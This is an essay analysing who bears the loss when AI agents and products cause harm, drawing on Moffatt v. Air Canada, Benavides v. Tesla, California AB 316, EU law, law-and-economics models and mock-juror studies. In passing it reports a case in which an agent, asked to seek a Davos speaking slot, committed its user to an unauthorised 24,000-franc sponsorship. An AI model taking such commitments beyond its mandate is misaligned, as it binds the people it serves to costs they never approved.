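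Employer-style liability puts the loss on the firm, which answers for its manager's carelessness and will have trouble disowning the agent's message. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger C$650.88 in damages after its website chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, rejecting its suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

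Employers are not usually liable for employees who abandon the job for their own purposes, and Yao would apply a similar limit to agents that drift away from their task. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the Davos forum, and while he slept it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the approach but not the sponsorship. Yao would have courts read the log of the interaction to find where the agent left the task. The bridge agent was still doing its task when it gave a wrong answer, because the firm had told it to answer questions about load limits.

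A log can show where things went wrong, but not how much of the blame each party bears. Mukherjee and Chang propose a graph of causes that would connect developers, deployers and users to the harm. Someone would still have to decide whether hiding a known fault is worse than skipping a review.

Product liability puts the loss on the developer. The owner could argue that the confusion over units was a design defect, or that the developer should have warned about it. American courts generally reject product claims for purely financial losses, so her claim is stronger because the bridge physically broke. If she had only lost a summer's bookings because the agent wrongly told her the bridge was unsafe, she would probably need a different claim.

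Contract terms can shift the loss again. Suppose the developer's terms require the firm to check all output and to reimburse the developer for any claim by the firm's clients. If a court enforces them, the firm pays the developer's $30,000 as well as its own $60,000. The terms don't reduce what the owner can claim, because she never agreed to them. A court may refuse to enforce the terms if the developer deliberately hid a fault. Some contracts shift losses to the developer instead. Microsoft, for example, has promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over what its AI tools generate.

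| Rule | Owner bears | Firm pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault, separate shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint liability, firm bankrupt | $10,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Employer-style liability, owner sues only the firm | $10,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| Product liability, owner sues only the developer | $10,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Separate shares, then the contract's reimbursement term | $10,000 | $90,000 | $0 |

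The rows where she sues one company assume joint liability, and that company could still seek a contribution from the other.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Miami jury made such a division in August 2025. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

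The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored their attention with a camera, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also claimed it had failed to warn drivers adequately. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that he had not read the company's warnings. It added that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

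The jurors found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. They put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share came to $42.6 million. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Reuters (2025) reported that he will not pay his share of the verdict. The victims therefore have only his settlement payment to cover the other $86 million.

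The jurors also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, more than four-fifths of the total. Such damages also depend on the defendant's state of mind. According to Tesla's motion, Florida law allows them against a manufacturer only on clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. A reckless company can therefore owe several times what it would owe for carelessness alone, which is its share of the loss.

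Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, which would cut them to about $128 million. A cap of three times the victims' whole loss would be $387 million, which would leave the punitive award unchanged. The division of fault could therefore affect the punishment as well as the compensation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March.

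Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the verdict makes manufacturers insure the public against reckless customers, and that manufacturers will respond by dropping new safety features. This worry is reasonable for the claim about automatic braking, since braking for objects outside the lane could also make cars stop for no reason. The argument is weaker against the claim that Tesla should have restricted where Autopilot worked. If McGee could not have switched it on, he might have watched the road. Tesla calls this speculation, and nobody can prove what he would have done.

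If McGee had been the one injured, Tesla could have owed nothing in compensation instead of $42.6 million. Marquette University Law School points out that in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing, and that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver.

### When the product gives advice

Someone who loses money by relying on AI advice is often in the same position as the driver. If a jury thinks she was mostly to blame for not checking, she may recover nothing, even if the developer was careless too. A client who trusted her professional adviser is more like the people beside the SUV.

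Advice also differs from driving because a person normally decides whether to act on it. Autopilot kept steering while McGee looked away, but an engineer who receives a draft can put off signing it. A developer can therefore more easily argue that the user's decision was the real cause of the harm. This argument is weaker for an agent that emails clients directly, because nobody at the firm has a chance to stop the message. The campsite owner had a chance to check, but she had asked the firm because she was not an engineer.

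American courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law did not apply to the ideas in the book. But it distinguished navigation charts for pilots, which other courts had treated as products because people use them like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be similar. An agent that misreads a load limit seems closer to a faulty chart than to a book, unlike a chatbot's essay on the history of bridges.

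### What California and the European Union require

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. The bill that created the section, AB 316, became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts says the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and describes the ban as narrow.

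AB 316 is narrow because defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability. They may also present evidence that others were at fault, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws. In the bridge case, the firm could not argue that the agent acted alone, but it could argue that the developer hid a known fault. The developer could reply that the firm had removed human review. California already made people liable for harm caused by their lack of ordinary care, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. AB 316 therefore stops both companies from blaming the software but does not specify how a jury should divide the loss between them.

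The EU's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs, but the most relevant ones cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

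The bridge agent would probably not count as high-risk. The Act also does not give victims a general right to damages, although a breach of it could help to prove negligence. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some damages claims easier, but withdrew it.

Compensation will depend more on the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. If a developer defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, so a developer that knew about a fault gains little by hiding its complaint files.

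The directive also divides losses differently from the Florida jury. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, though the victim's own fault can. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the bystanders in *Benavides* all of their compensation and could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him. Contract terms cannot limit the victim's rights.

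The campsite owner would still get nothing for her bridge under the directive, because it excludes property that people use only for business, though she could claim for a broken leg. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so it will not help most people who lose money because of bad AI advice. Its preamble states that information is not itself a product, and courts will have to decide when a false answer is a defect in the software and when it is only false information.

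### Whoever can check most cheaply

These rules determine who pays for a loss but don't settle who ought to. A common answer in the economics of law is that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, as Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). That person then has a reason to take the precaution, and nobody spends more on safety than necessary.

In the bridge case, suppose the developer could fix the confusion over units for $200,000. If 1,000 firms use its system, that is $200 a firm. The engineer's firm could have someone review all 500 of the system's answers about load limits each year for $20 each, or $10,000 a year. Each client could hire an independent engineer for $1,500. The developer can prevent this type of error most cheaply. But if the agent had read the units correctly and the firm's file had contained the wrong limit, the firm could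 have found the mistake much more cheaply than the developer. It therefore makes sense to assign responsibility by type of error rather than make one party responsible for all of the system's output.

Responsibility also depends on what each party knew. The firm might have found the confusion over units with a few test questions, but it had no particular reason to ask them. The developer already had the complaints and could have warned users with almost no effort. By keeping quiet, it made checking harder for everyone else.

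*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, gives a reason to distrust this kind of calculation. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the technology and its makers by taking the blame for a failure she had little control over. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and suddenly returned control to pilots who did not understand what was happening. The safety driver in Uber's 2018 crash is a similar case.

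The nearest person often looks like the cheapest checker because she is already there and others bear the losses from her mistakes. A reviewer who must approve 300 outputs an hour seems to cost a few cents an output, but at that pace she isn't really checking them. Courts can answer much of Elish's objection by counting the full cost of an effective check, including the time, training and authority it requires. By that measure, the developer or the employer is often the cheaper checker. Some people remain properly responsible, such as a lawyer who has a week to look up six citations, because she controls whether she does it.

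### A model of checking and accuracy

Calabresi's approach is harder to apply when one party can make errors less frequent and another can catch the rest. De Chiara, Manna and Singh analyse this problem mathematically in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (2026). An expert, such as an architect, chooses between a safe design and a risky one. The risky design brings her an extra gain V over the safe one, but with probability q it causes harm H to somebody else and a reputational loss d to her.

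An AI system advises a user. With probability ρ, its advice rests on sound information and is correct. Otherwise the system hallucinates and its advice is right half the time, so the overall probability of correct advice is ρ + (1 − ρ)/2. The user can pay k to check the advice, which exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer can spend money to raise ρ, but the user can't see how much it has spent.

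If the expert is liable for the harm, she has the right incentives to check the system's advice and to choose a design, because she bears all the consequences. But the developer has no reason to improve the system, since the expert cannot see the improvement and will not pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may follow bad advice because the developer will pay for the harm.

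One of their numerical examples uses V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. The formulas then give these results when the expert is liable and the AI system recommends the risky design:

| Chance that the advice is sound (ρ) | What the liable expert does |
|---|---|
| Below 14% | Ignores the advice and chooses the safe design |
| 14% to 89% | Checks, and takes the risk if she finds no hallucination |
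| Above 89% | Takes the risk without checking |

If the developer is liable instead, the expert always takes the risk without checking, because her expected loss of reputation (0.3 × 4 = 1.2) is smaller than her gain of 4. Developer liability still produces more total value once ρ starts above about 65%. At that point the developer's investment raises ρ to about 76%, and the increase is worth more than the checks the expert no longer makes.

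De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable can be better than making the developer liable only when it gets her to check the AI's output and checking is worthwhile. Once the technology is good enough, they find that making the developer liable is always better, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

Another option is to make the developer liable only if the expert has checked, but this can lead her to check merely to shift the liability, even when the check is not worth making. Splitting the loss produces some of the benefits of each rule, since a larger share for the expert encourages her to check and a smaller one encourages the developer to invest in accuracy. However, if experts get better at catching errors, the developer expects to pay for fewer of them and may invest too little.

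The model assumes that the expert can always afford to pay, which is not true of every small firm. It also assumes that hallucinations are random, but the confusion over pounds and kilograms was a repeated error that the developer knew about. Its most important assumption is that buyers cannot see how accurate a system is. If they could, making the expert liable would be the best rule, because she would pay more for a more accurate system, which would give the developer a reason to build one.

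### Protecting developers who disclose

The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, relies on disclosure of this kind. It would protect a developer from civil liability for errors when a professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses its system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish information about how the system works, how well it performs and where it fails, and update it within 30 days of discovering an important new type of failure. The bill would not protect developers who act recklessly or commit deliberate misconduct.

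In the bridge case the bill might not apply, because no professional stood between the agent and the campsite owner. If the engineer had read the agent's answer and passed it on, the developer would owe nothing provided it had published the problem with units, and the engineer and her firm would have to pay. The developer would lose its protection if it had known about the problem for months and said nothing.

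The bill's best feature is that it gives developers a strong reason to disclose what they know. But De Chiara and colleagues' result holds only if buyers know how accurate a system is at their own work, which they usually can't learn from a list of known failures or a published error rate. The bill would also protect a developer that disclosed a fault instead of fixing it for $200 a customer. A better version would remove the protection when a developer knows about a serious fault and could fix it cheaply but doesn't.

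### How mock jurors judge doctors

Juries decide many of these cases, and *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how people judge a doctor who accepts or rejects AI advice. About 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either the standard drug dose for a cancer patient or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every story. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the system recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgment of the doctor.

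In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard, Bruno and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist accused of missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. They varied what an AI system had found and whether participants learned its error rate.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
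|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; half of its warnings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning more harshly than one who had no AI system. This gives doctors a reason to follow AI advice even when they have good grounds to doubt it. In the brain bleed case, the difference disappeared when participants learned that half of the system's warnings were false. This is sensible, because a doctor who sees many false alarms is less blameworthy for dismissing a warning. Learning the error rate had a much smaller effect in the cancer case.

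Error rates can therefore protect users in court as well as help them decide what to check. This is another reason to make developers publish them, but it depends on lawyers explaining the figures to jurors. Unlike these participants, real jurors deliberate together and hear expert witnesses.

Participants in both experiments judged only the doctor, so the results can't show how much blame they would have put on the developer or the hospital. In *Benavides*, the jurors could divide the fault, and they placed a third of it on the manufacturer even though the driver had admitted that he was not watching the road.
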